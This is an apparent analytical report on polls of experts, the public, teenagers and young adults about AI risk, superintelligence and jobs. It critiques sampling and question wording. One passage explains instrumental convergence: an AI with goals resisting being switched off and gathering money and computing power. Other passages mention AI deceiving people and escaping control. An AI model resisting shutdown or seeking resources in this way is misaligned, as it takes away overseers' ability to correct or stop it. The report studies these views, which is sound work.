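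*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports numbers that look far more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, revising their answers after reading each other's anonymous reasons. If companies and governments took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. For dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, they put the chance at 21.5%, or 12% if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions.

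Most of the gap between 21.5% and the panel's 1% for 2030 probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues included anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is not very high. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects that, if AI progress is slow, Americans will report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, total losses would pass $100 billion well before 2030, although AI would cause only part of them.

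The method may also have raised the numbers. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, and people tend to choose a field because they think its problems are serious. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

### Reasons for disagreement among experts

Expert forecasts differ so widely that some must be badly wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI has since proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. This favours the experts who expected faster progress, though a single event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong.

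Experts' dates for AGI vary with the definition too. In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That definition covered only non-physical work, yet in 2023 Grace and colleagues' respondents had given an earlier date, 2047, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which should be harder. The panel's question was also unusual in asking whether most panellists would one day agree that AGI existed. The institute had already revised its first report after criticism of a similar framing, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

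Field's survey offers an explanation for the disagreement about danger. It covered 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with statements based on the objections from Gates's interviews, and their answers tended to fall into two groups. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool and was more likely to think that AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

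AI experts and the public disagree mainly about whether an off switch would work. If an AI has no goals, switching it off is easy, and the main danger is people who misuse it. But an AI with goals has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. It also has a reason to gain money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this "instrumental convergence".

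The least worried respondents knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence. In the full sample, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with that figure. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry.

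People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and may then take jobs in safety research, so this result doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes experts worried. The sample is also weak, because only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and about ten of them were safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme.

The two groups still had much in common. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An expert can hold both views, for example by thinking that a 50% estimate of catastrophe is absurd but that 2% is still far too high to ignore.

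### Does the public fear AI because it knows less?

There is some evidence for this view. In Pew's survey, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public, and among those who had used one, experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to find it very or extremely helpful. People who have never seen AI do anything useful for them may well underestimate its benefits. The German public also thought it more likely than experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape control within ten years.

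Experience may also explain why the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are more positive than Pew's respondents. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The experts' figures were nearly the same, at 57.5% on the panel and 56% in Pew's survey. Many of the panel's public members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to resemble the US population. They may know more about AI than most people, but they may also have been more interested in technology and more optimistic from the start.

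Ignorance explains the fear of catastrophe less well. AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, yet the median researcher gave human extinction or a comparable outcome a 5% to 10% chance. Seniority made little difference to their estimates. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI.

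The public is sometimes less worried than experts. Americans gave lower odds to a major AI accident or attack than experts did, and fewer of them expected AI to reduce jobs for truck drivers (33% against 62%) and lawyers (23% against 38%). In these cases, a better-informed public might worry more.

Some new information can increase fear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50% before the event, and 70% afterwards among the 89 people who answered both times. The event included a two-sided conversation, but people who attend a talk about such a book are hardly typical, and no comparison group heard a different talk.

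The public may also be more negative because it has more to lose. Three-quarters of the experts Pew surveyed thought AI would benefit them personally, which is reasonable for people who make their living from it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to AI developers and governments. Most Americans in Pew's survey had little confidence in either. A call centre worker could understand AI well, accept forecasts of longer lives and faster growth, and still expect to end up worse off.

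## What teenagers think: surveys of 13- to 18-year-olds

Pollsters have rarely asked people under 18 about superintelligence. The closest example is a YouGov poll from summer 2024, in which 47% of US teenagers were concerned that advanced AI might escape human control. Most other surveys of teenagers deal with homework, chatbots and careers. In the best of these, teenagers are more hopeful about AI than adults are, and more hopeful about its effects on themselves than on society.

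### A poll that teenagers commissioned

The Center for Youth and AI, an advocacy group founded by two teenagers, Saheb Gulati and Jason Hausenloy, commissioned YouGov to poll 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18. TIME, which first published the results, reports that 80% of respondents considered it "extremely" or "somewhat" important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI. The healthcare figures in the table come from Lazzaro's *Teens are using AI, but are worried about what it means* (2024).

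| Issue for lawmakers | Extremely or somewhat important |
|---|---|
| Access to healthcare | 87% |
| Affordability of healthcare | 87% |
| Risks of AI | 80% |
| Social inequality | 78% |
| Climate change | 77% |

AI's two-point lead over inequality and climate change could easily be chance. If answers about two issues were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points before weighting. Teenagers who call one issue important probably tend to call others important too, which makes the margin smaller, but not small enough to rule out chance.

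Respondents rated each issue separately, so they could call all of them important, and more than three-quarters called each of these five important. Lazzaro writes that teenagers see AI as a "top issue for government regulation", but "somewhat important" means less than that. When The Argument limited US voters to two issues in 2026, only 6% named AI, and a similar limit might well have lowered the teenagers' figure. AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control is close to the 80%, but AP-NORC counted only "extremely" and "very" important answers.

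The poll also included no questions about which specific policies lawmakers should adopt, so the 80% could include both teenagers who want lessons on spotting fake videos and teenagers who want to ban superintelligence.

TIME reports that more respondents were concerned about misinformation from AI (59%) and deepfakes (58%) than about "advanced autonomous AI" escaping human control (47%). An AI could escape control without being more intelligent than people, as some computer viruses have done, so even this question isn't strictly about superintelligence. It also measures concern, not how likely teenagers think an escape is.

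The sponsor had an interest in finding high levels of concern about AI. Encode Justice, a youth-led group that had backed an AI safety bill in California, advised on the questions. Its president told TIME that the group would take the data to meetings with policymakers. But the questionnaire also let respondents express positive views of AI, and on some questions they did. For example, 57% were in favour of AI-generated art, film and music, and fewer than a third were concerned about copyright.

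It is less clear that the sample was typical. In the poll, 47% used tools like ChatGPT several times a week or more. At about the same time, in early August 2024, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 1,440 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. *Optimism and Uncertainty* (Bickham, Powell and colleagues, 2024) reports that 54% of them had ever used generative AI. If both figures were right, nearly nine in ten teenagers who had ever tried these tools would have been using them at least several times a week, which is hard to believe. Either YouGov reached unusually keen users or the Digital Wellness Lab reached unusually few users. TIME doesn't explain how YouGov recruited its respondents.

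### Pew's survey of teenagers and their parents

The Pew Research Center used a much better sample a year later. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, describe its survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, each paired with a parent, from 25 September to 9 October 2025. The margin of error is 3.3 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.65, so the sample is worth roughly 880 unweighted interviews. The questionnaire that the Pew Research Center published gives the teenagers' full answers about AI's impact over the next 20 years:

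| Impact of AI | On society | On me personally |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 11% | 11% |
| Somewhat positive | 20% | 25% |
| Equally positive and negative | 34% | 32% |
| Somewhat negative | 18% | 12% |
| Very negative | 8% | 3% |
| Not sure | 8% | 17% |

Boys were more hopeful than girls, both for themselves (41% of boys were positive, against 30% of girls) and for society (35% against 27%). Among both adults and AI experts, men are also more positive than women.

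Teenagers who expected a positive or negative effect on society then wrote their main reason. Among the optimists, 30% wrote that AI would make life better or easier, 20% mentioned learning or finding information, and 19% mentioned efficiency. Only 5% mentioned health, although more than 80% of Swedish adults, when asked directly, expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

The pessimists worried most about people relying on AI too much and losing their creativity or ability to think critically (34%), followed by job losses (25%) and misinformation (13%). The Family Online Safety Institute's *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025) also found that loss of critical thinking was the top fear, in a survey of 1,000 US 15- to 18-year-olds who use generative AI.

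Fears closer to the usual worries about superintelligence were rare. Among Pew's pessimists, 7% described AI as a threat and another 6% thought people would misuse it. One girl combined the two, writing that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans". Pessimists made up 26% of the sample, so only about 2% of all teenagers called AI a threat. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Pew did not ask the 34% who expected equal good and harm for their reasons. If they had mentioned a threat as often as the pessimists did, the total would be about 4%.

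Pew asked parents and teenagers different questions, and the published questions for parents are only about chatbots, so the survey can't show whether parents are more worried than their children about the future of AI. While 64% of teenagers used chatbots, only 51% of parents thought their teenager did. And 58% of parents were not comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, which 12% of teenagers had done.

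The best available comparison is Pew's 2024 survey of US adults, in which 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years and 35% expected a negative one. Teenagers were asked about the impact on society instead, and 31% expected it to be positive and 26% negative. The surveys were also a year apart, but the 14-point gap in the positive share is too large to be explained by sampling error. Parents of teenagers may differ from other adults.

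### What recruitment through parents does to a sample

Pollsters have no public list of teenagers to sample from, and they usually need a parent's permission to interview a minor. Pew's contractor, Ipsos, therefore started with its standing panel of randomly recruited adults and invited 3,516 members who had said they were parents of teenagers. Parents who took part answered questions and gave permission for their child to do so. If they had several children aged 13 to 17, Ipsos selected one at random. McClain and colleagues report that 2,067 of the households that replied were eligible and that 1,458 of these completed both questionnaires.

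This method preserves random selection, which is a big advantage over a website that any teenager can join. But it misses teenagers who don't live with a parent, and it lets parents decide whether their child takes part. Parents who distrust technology may be more likely to refuse, and their children may share their distrust. If only 20% of teenagers in the 609 eligible households that dropped out expected AI to be good for them, the figure for all eligible households would be about 31%, not 36%. The bias could also go the other way if worried parents were especially keen to have their child's opinion heard.

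The response rate is 1.2% after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Rates this low are common for panels of this kind.

A teenager may also answer less honestly if a parent is in the room. This probably affects answers about cheating or emotional support more than answers about society in 20 years, on which few teenagers have anything to hide.

### Hope for oneself and worry about society

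In Pew's survey, 36% of teenagers expected AI to be good for them and 15% expected it to be bad for them. They were almost evenly divided about society, with 31% expecting AI to be good for it and 26% expecting it to be bad. At most 26% of teenagers expected AI to be good for them but bad for society. Possibly none did, because the 36% who were hopeful for themselves and the 26% who were worried about society add up to only 62%, so the two groups need not overlap.

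Of the teenagers surveyed, 26% expected AI to harm society and 15% expected it to harm them, so at least 11% expected it to harm society but did not expect it to harm them. Many of these teenagers may have been unsure about themselves. The share who were unsure was nine points higher on the question about themselves than on the one about society, while the positive share was only five points higher. A 14-year-old who doesn't know what job they will have can believe that AI will cause unemployment without knowing whether it will affect them.

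Teenagers can consistently be hopeful for themselves and worried about society. One boy told Pew that people would need to know how to use AI to avoid being left behind. Anyone who agrees and expects to be good at using it can look forward to a successful career while expecting others to lose theirs. In the 2024 YouGov poll, nearly two-thirds of teenagers said they considered AI when planning their careers, so many may think they can adapt. Some harms, such as a flood of false information before an election, also damage a society without much affecting any particular person.

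As a group, however, teenagers may be too optimistic about their own prospects. People generally think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others, and some teenagers who expect to do well will be wrong. They could all be right if older workers bore most of the losses, but employers can also replace junior staff first. Adults in Pew's 2024 survey were also more hopeful for themselves than for the country (24% against 17%), so the gap doesn't seem to be unique to teenagers.

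The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Teenagers answered the question about society first, and most of those with a clear opinion then explained it. Some had therefore just written about job losses or laziness before the question about themselves, which could have made them gloomier or led them to see themselves as exceptions. Pew could have tested this by asking half the sample about themselves first.

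### Brazil, France and the rest of Europe

The Digital Wellness Lab surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 in three countries in November and December 2025. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, report how respondents felt about AI's impact on young people:

| Country | Sample | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,010 | 35% | 22% | 43% |
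| France | 1,076 | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Brazil | 928 | 16% | 16% | 68% |

Brazilian teenagers were far more positive than the others. They also used chatbots most, with 46% using them daily compared with about 20% in France. Using AI might make people like it, or people who already like it might use it more. The Brazilians surveyed also probably came from richer families than average, since 56% attended private schools and 58% lived in a major capital.

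All respondents came from commercial panels and had already used a chatbot, which excludes teenagers who avoid AI. French and Brazilian teenagers also needed a parent's consent to take part, while Americans could consent for themselves. Some sceptical families in France and Brazil could therefore have opted out, although the French results suggest that many still took part.

In all three countries, teenagers rated misuse of AI, such as deepfakes and scams, highest among four concerns. About half of the Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The Digital Wellness Lab's published questionnaire listed personal data and the environment as the other two concerns, so teenagers could not say they feared losing control of AI. Google sponsored the study, and the lead researcher has worked for Google as a paid consultant, which the questionnaire disclosed to respondents.

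Bickham and colleagues also suggest, on poor evidence, that discomfort with AI is fading. They note that 29% of the Americans found chatbots creepy, down from 35% in the Digital Wellness Lab's 2024 survey. But the 2024 survey also included teenagers who had heard of generative AI and never used it, and people who find something creepy tend to avoid it. The Family Online Safety Institute's 2025 survey, which covered only users, found 44% agreement with a similar statement.

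Google also commissioned a survey of more than 7,000 teenagers in seven European countries with Livity, a youth consultancy. eWeek's *Google Study* reports that 40% used AI daily or almost daily, and describes teenagers as seeing AI as a tool for learning and creativity. The sample is large, but the reported results cover only what teenagers do with existing products and how this helps them, and Google has a commercial interest in both topics because it sells such products.

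### What little this shows about superintelligence

Some teenagers have thought about AI taking over. *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* (2024), a joint report by the Center for Digital Thriving, Common Sense Media and the non-profit Hopelab, describes a survey of 1,274 Americans aged 14 to 22 in October and November 2023. The concerns that young people raised included "AI taking over the world". The survey took place several months before the YouGov poll that TIME presented as the first in-depth look at young people's concerns. Such comments don't show how many young people believed that AI would take over.

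More recent surveys have added a great deal about use and very little about superintelligence:

- Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI.
- Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) is mainly about differences in AI use between groups of students, despite its title.
- Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* covers schoolwork, but also reports which skills teenagers think will matter most in future. Working well with others was chosen by 55%.

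The last result comes from a question about which skills will matter most, which assumes that some human skills will matter. The result therefore doesn't show that teenagers expect people to remain useful whatever AI can do. Respondents could not use their answers to express the fear of a 17-year-old in the YouGov poll, whom Lazzaro quotes as not wanting to live in a world where "we're not needed anymore".

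Pew's results are a poor guide to opinions on superintelligence too, even though it could arrive within the 20 years that Pew asked about. Pew described AI as technology that learns to do human tasks, such as recognising or generating text and pictures, and most of the reasons teenagers gave for their views would also apply to a slightly better ChatGPT. Teenagers were also unimpressed by existing AI. Only 15% thought it would make better hiring decisions than people who hire for a living, and 22% thought it would be better at medical diagnosis. Teaching a skill was the only one of six tasks at which clearly more teenagers expected AI to do better than people (34%) than to do worse (26%).

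Even a teenager who was thinking of superintelligence could expect AI to be good for society and still see a real risk of disaster, as many AI researchers do. So Pew's 31% can't be read as the share of teenagers who would be happy for companies to build superintelligence.

The surveys suggest that many teenagers worry about loss of control when a pollster mentions it, but that few think of it themselves. In the YouGov poll, 47% were worried about it, while about 2% raised it in answer to Pew's open question. The two figures come from different samples, and Pew asked for only one main reason, so the real gap is smaller than 45 points. Even so, loss of control seems to have low salience for teenagers, as AI does for voters.

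These results may also be out of date. Nearly all of them predate the warnings of September 2026, and attitudes among slightly older people were already changing. California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* describes growing scepticism in an early 2026 Gallup poll of people aged 14 to 29, and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports rising concern among young adults.

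Pew's 2025 fieldwork overlapped with Bryson Gillette's poll of adults about superhuman AI, and Pew's method would be well suited to finding out more. If pairs of parents and teenagers read the same definition and answered the same question separately, researchers could compare the generations within families that share an income, a neighbourhood and often a political outlook.

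## What young adults think, and whether age explains it

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried about AI of any age group in the United States. They have since become about as worried as most older groups, and in some polls from 2026 they were the most pessimistic. They also seem gloomier than the teenagers in Pew's 2025 survey, who were slightly more likely to expect AI to be good for society than bad. Nearly all of this evidence is about AI in general or jobs, not superintelligence.

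### Results by age in the 2026 polls

Three organisations published detailed results by age. The oldest group in the table is people aged 65 and over, except in the Quinnipiac poll, where it is Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964).

| Poll, 2026 | Subject | Answer | Under 30 | Oldest | Gap exceeds margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | AI in general | More concerned than excited | 55% | 59% | No |
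| Quinnipiac, March | AI in general | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% | 82% | No |
| Quinnipiac, March | Jobs | Fewer job opportunities | 81% | 66% | Yes |
| Annenberg, February–March | AI in general | Negative impact on the US | 53% | 32% | Yes |
| Annenberg, June–July | AI in general | Negative impact on the US | 47% | 30% | Yes |
| Annenberg, June–July | Jobs | Negative impact on jobs | 69% | 50% | Yes |

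In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 213 respondents were under 30 and 289 were 65 or older. Given these group sizes and the survey's design effect of 1.67, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 11 points, well below the gaps of 17 and 19 points. But the youngest group was only five points more negative about AI's impact on the country than people aged 30 to 49, which could easily be chance. On that question, the clearest divide is between the oldest respondents and everyone else.

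The 15-point gap on jobs between Gen Z (here born 1997 to 2008) and Baby Boomers in the Quinnipiac University Poll is probably real. If the poll included 200 Gen Z respondents and 350 Baby Boomers, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points. General concern about AI hardly varied between these generations, but age mattered more on specific questions. For example, Gen Z opposed, by 69% to 24%, letting the military use AI to select targets, while people born before 1946 narrowly supported it.

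Polls on the pace of AI development disagree about which age group is more worried. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over in AP-NORC's September poll. It gives no percentages by age, and with a few hundred people in each group, the gap would need to be around ten points to be convincing. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters under 30 were also more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour slower, more careful development.

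Two YouGov polls found that younger adults were less concerned than older adults about the pace of AI. In the first, held from 9 to 11 May, 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over (YouGov, 2026). In the second, about three weeks later, 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults (YouGov, 2026).

Polls also conflict over jobs. CBS News (2026) reports that younger people were less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs. YouGov conducted that poll too, so all three contrary results come from one company's panel of volunteers. Young people who sign up for online surveys may like technology more than others their age. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number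 of jobs, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59. Several polls suggest that young adults are gloomier about jobs than pensioners, but polls disagree on whether they are gloomier than the middle-aged.

### One question that mentions superintelligence

The undergraduate-led Yale Youth Poll came closest to asking young adults about superintelligence. Its *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) describes a March survey of 3,429 registered voters, 2,008 of them aged 18 to 34. When considering the greatest risks of AI, young respondents put less emphasis than the whole sample on "possible AI superintelligence", sophisticated cyberattacks and the displacement of blue-collar workers, and were far more concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

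This result is about priorities, so a young voter could fear superintelligence as much as an older one does and still rank it lower because environmental damage worries them more. The summary gives no percentages for these risks, so the size of the difference is unclear. Its stated margins of error, 1.4 points for all voters and 2.0 for young voters, are too small. The formula for a simple random sample gives 1.7 and 2.2 at the usual 95% confidence level, before any allowance for weighting.

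AI in general was also a low priority. When voters of all ages chose the more important of two issues, they picked AI only 24% of the time, compared with 84% for the cost of living. Yale's summary doesn't include figures for students' fear of human extinction, and neither do the accounts of the Harvard and Generation Lab polls.

### Surveys of young adults alone

The polling company Generation Lab ran two surveys of Americans aged 18 to 34 that were published in August 2026. Axios sponsored one, which had 1,075 respondents, and published it as Axios' *Youth poll*. The business broadcaster CNBC sponsored the other, which had 1,088 respondents and is the source of TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Because the same company ran both, they are not independent checks on each other.

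In the CNBC survey, 45% expected AI to harm their careers and 10% expected it to help. Most respondents distrusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. TechRadar's headline says that distrust is increasing, but the article gives no earlier figures.

The Axios poll found that 27% of respondents believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research has found a lower actual share of job losses from AI. But the two figures measure different things, because many people can know the same unemployed worker. If each respondent knows 50 workers and 0.6% of workers have lost their jobs to AI, about 26% of respondents will know at least one of them (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). The respondents who reported a job loss could therefore be mostly right even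 if such losses are rare, although they may wrongly blame AI for ordinary redundancies.

In the same poll, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. That figure includes people who were uncomfortable then and still are, so it doesn't measure how many are comfortable now.

The Harvard Youth Poll has the best sample. Harvard's Institute of Politics runs it twice a year, surveying people aged 18 to 29 from Ipsos's randomly recruited panel. The latest edition surveyed 2,024 people from 30 September to 7 October 2026, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. In it, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) gives higher figures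 for rising prices (79%) and the power of large corporations (68%).

A year earlier, 59% of respondents in the Harvard poll saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration, according to Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America* (2025). SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions* adds that 44% expected AI to reduce opportunities and 14% expected it to create them. The rise from 59% to 64% isn't good evidence that worry grew, because the later question was about financial security rather than job prospects.

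Young adults seldom bring up AI unprompted. The spring 2026 edition of Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* asked 2,018 people to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most. Only 1% named jobs or unemployment, and the published categories do not include AI.

### Does a quarter of Gen Z think AI is conscious?

Al-Sibai's *A Staggering Number of Gen Z Think AI Is Already Conscious* reports a survey of 2,000 members of Gen Z by EduBirdie, a company that sells essay writing. A quarter believed AI was "already conscious", and another 52% thought it would become so. 58% expected AI to "take over" the world, and 44% thought this could happen within 20 years.

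For a random sample of 2,000, the margin of error on 25% would be about 1.9 points. But Al-Sibai doesn't explain how EduBirdie found its respondents or whether it weighted their answers. If it recruited through its own website, for example, the sample would be mostly students seeking essay help, whose views on AI may be unusual. Al-Sibai also doesn't give the respondents' ages, and Gen Z, which the article defines as people born from 1997 to 2012, includes many children.

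The article doesn't say what EduBirdie meant by "conscious" either, or whether respondents could answer that they didn't know. One person may take the word to mean that a chatbot feels pain, and another only that it keeps track of a conversation. Someone with no opinion who had to pick an answer might well choose "not yet, but it will be" because it sounds moderate. EduBirdie also benefits from a surprising result, because the news coverage it attracts is free advertising.

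After reading a definition, 17% of US adults in the Sentience Institute's usual 2024 sample thought that sentient AI already existed, so EduBirdie's figure of 25% isn't absurd. The eight-point difference isn't evidence that Gen Z is more credulous, because the two surveys differed in sample and wording, and EduBirdie didn't survey older people. EduBirdie's published method supports only the claim that about 500 of its 2,000 respondents chose "already conscious".

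### Age, generation and events

A gap between young and old in one poll can have at least three causes. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life, such as looking for a first job. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they age. A period effect comes from events at the time of the poll and can change the views of every age group.

Suppose a poll in 2026 finds that 60% of 25-year-olds, 50% of 45-year-olds and 40% of 65-year-olds are worried about AI. Either of the first two causes could produce this pattern, but they lead to different predictions for 2046.

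| Age | Worried in 2026 | 2046, if age is the cause | 2046, if birth cohort is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 45 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 65 | 40% | 40% | 50% |

If age is the cause, today's 25-year-olds will be calmer by 45, and a new group of worried young people will have replaced them. If birth cohort is the cause, 60% of them will still be worried at 45. The 70% figure for the next 25-year-olds is based on the assumption that worry keeps rising from each cohort to the next at the same rate.

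A second poll in 2046 might still not settle the matter. Suppose it finds the numbers in the last column. Birth cohort would explain them, but so would an age effect combined with events that make everyone half a point more worried each year, or ten points over 20 years. The difficulty is that a person's age equals the current year minus their year of birth. For any number k,

k × age + k × birth year − k × current year = 0

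so adding this expression to a formula that predicts worry changes none of its predictions. It does change how much the formula attributes to age, birth cohort and events. More polls can't remove this ambiguity without some further assumption, for example that events affect all ages equally.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because nobody's birth year changes and people age only one year at a time. Pew has asked the same question six times. Park gives the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

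| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. This rise was almost certainly a period effect. After 2023, concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30, barely changed among people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65, and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

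Many young adults must have changed their minds since 2021, because the arrival of a more worried generation can't account for the rise in concern among the young. People aged 23 to 29 in 2026 were already adults in 2021, and they make up about seven-twelfths of the youngest group. If 31% of them were concerned in 2021 and they had kept their views, 89% of those aged 18 to 22 would have to be concerned to bring the group up to 55%.

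Gallup found a similar change using a different question. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group.

Recent events have apparently affected the young more than others. This could be because of their stage of life, since a weak market for entry-level jobs matters most to people looking for those jobs. It could also be because of their generation. *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) interviews Betsy Fischer Martin, director of Harvard's Institute of Politics, who points out that these young adults grew up with political polarisation, distrust of institutions and COVID-19. If that upbringing is the reason, the same people may still be distrustful at 45. Six years of data are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

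### Testing four explanations

CBS News suggests that familiarity with AI makes young people less pessimistic about jobs. But a professor quoted in Quinnipiac's release notes that the generation most familiar with AI tools is the least optimistic about the labour market. Annenberg's data fit the first view better. In its summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month.

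Young adults use AI more than people over 65 do, which by itself should make them more positive. If views depended only on how much people used AI, about 38% of adults under 30 and 42% of people over 65 would have been negative. The actual figures were 47% and 30%, so differences in use make the age gap harder to explain.

Knowledge of AI may be related to concern about AI differently than use is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Gen Z respondents also rated their own knowledge much higher than Baby Boomers rated theirs.

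Party does not fully explain why young adults are more negative about AI, although they lean towards the Democrats, who are more worried about it. In Annenberg's spring wave, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 45% of Democrats. Axios reports that in Harvard's 2025 poll, majorities of young adults in both parties saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

Party matters more for opinions on the pace of development, where AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. But if one age group had ten points more Democrats and ten points fewer Republicans than another, that difference in party makeup would produce an age gap of only about two points.

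**General pessimism.** Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Axios that young people were "thumbs-down on everything" and that AI was an easy thing to blame. In the Harvard poll, only 9% of respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 69% were more fearful than hopeful about its future.

The timing fits this explanation poorly, because young adults were just as unhappy about the country in 2024 but much less worried about AI. Boles quotes the poll's director, John Della Volpe, as saying that the figure was also 9% in spring 2024. Only 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI that year, 16 points fewer than in 2026.

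Pessimism about money fits the rise in fear of AI better. Peck and Talev report that in autumn 2021, 39% of young adults expected to be better off than their parents and 17% expected to be worse off. In autumn 2026 the figures were 25% and 27%. Pessimism about money and fear of AI both grew over those five years, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other, and fear of AI may itself lead young adults to expect to be poorer.

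**Job prospects.** Young adults became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs at about the same time as they became more negative about AI overall. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 13 points between 2025 and 2026, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose 11 points. Worry about jobs is probably an important part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. In Annenberg's summer wave, adults under 30 were 19 points more negative than people over 65 about AI's effect on jobs, and 32 points more negative about its effect on the environment.

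The fear also seems to be more about finding work than losing it. In Annenberg's spring wave, about a third of employed under-30s were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with nearly half of workers aged 30 to 49. In the Harvard IOP survey that spring, 70% of students at four-year colleges thought their classmates would find it difficult to get a permanent job after graduating, but that question was about the economy and did not mention AI.

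## Young people's own accounts: essays, interviews and focus groups

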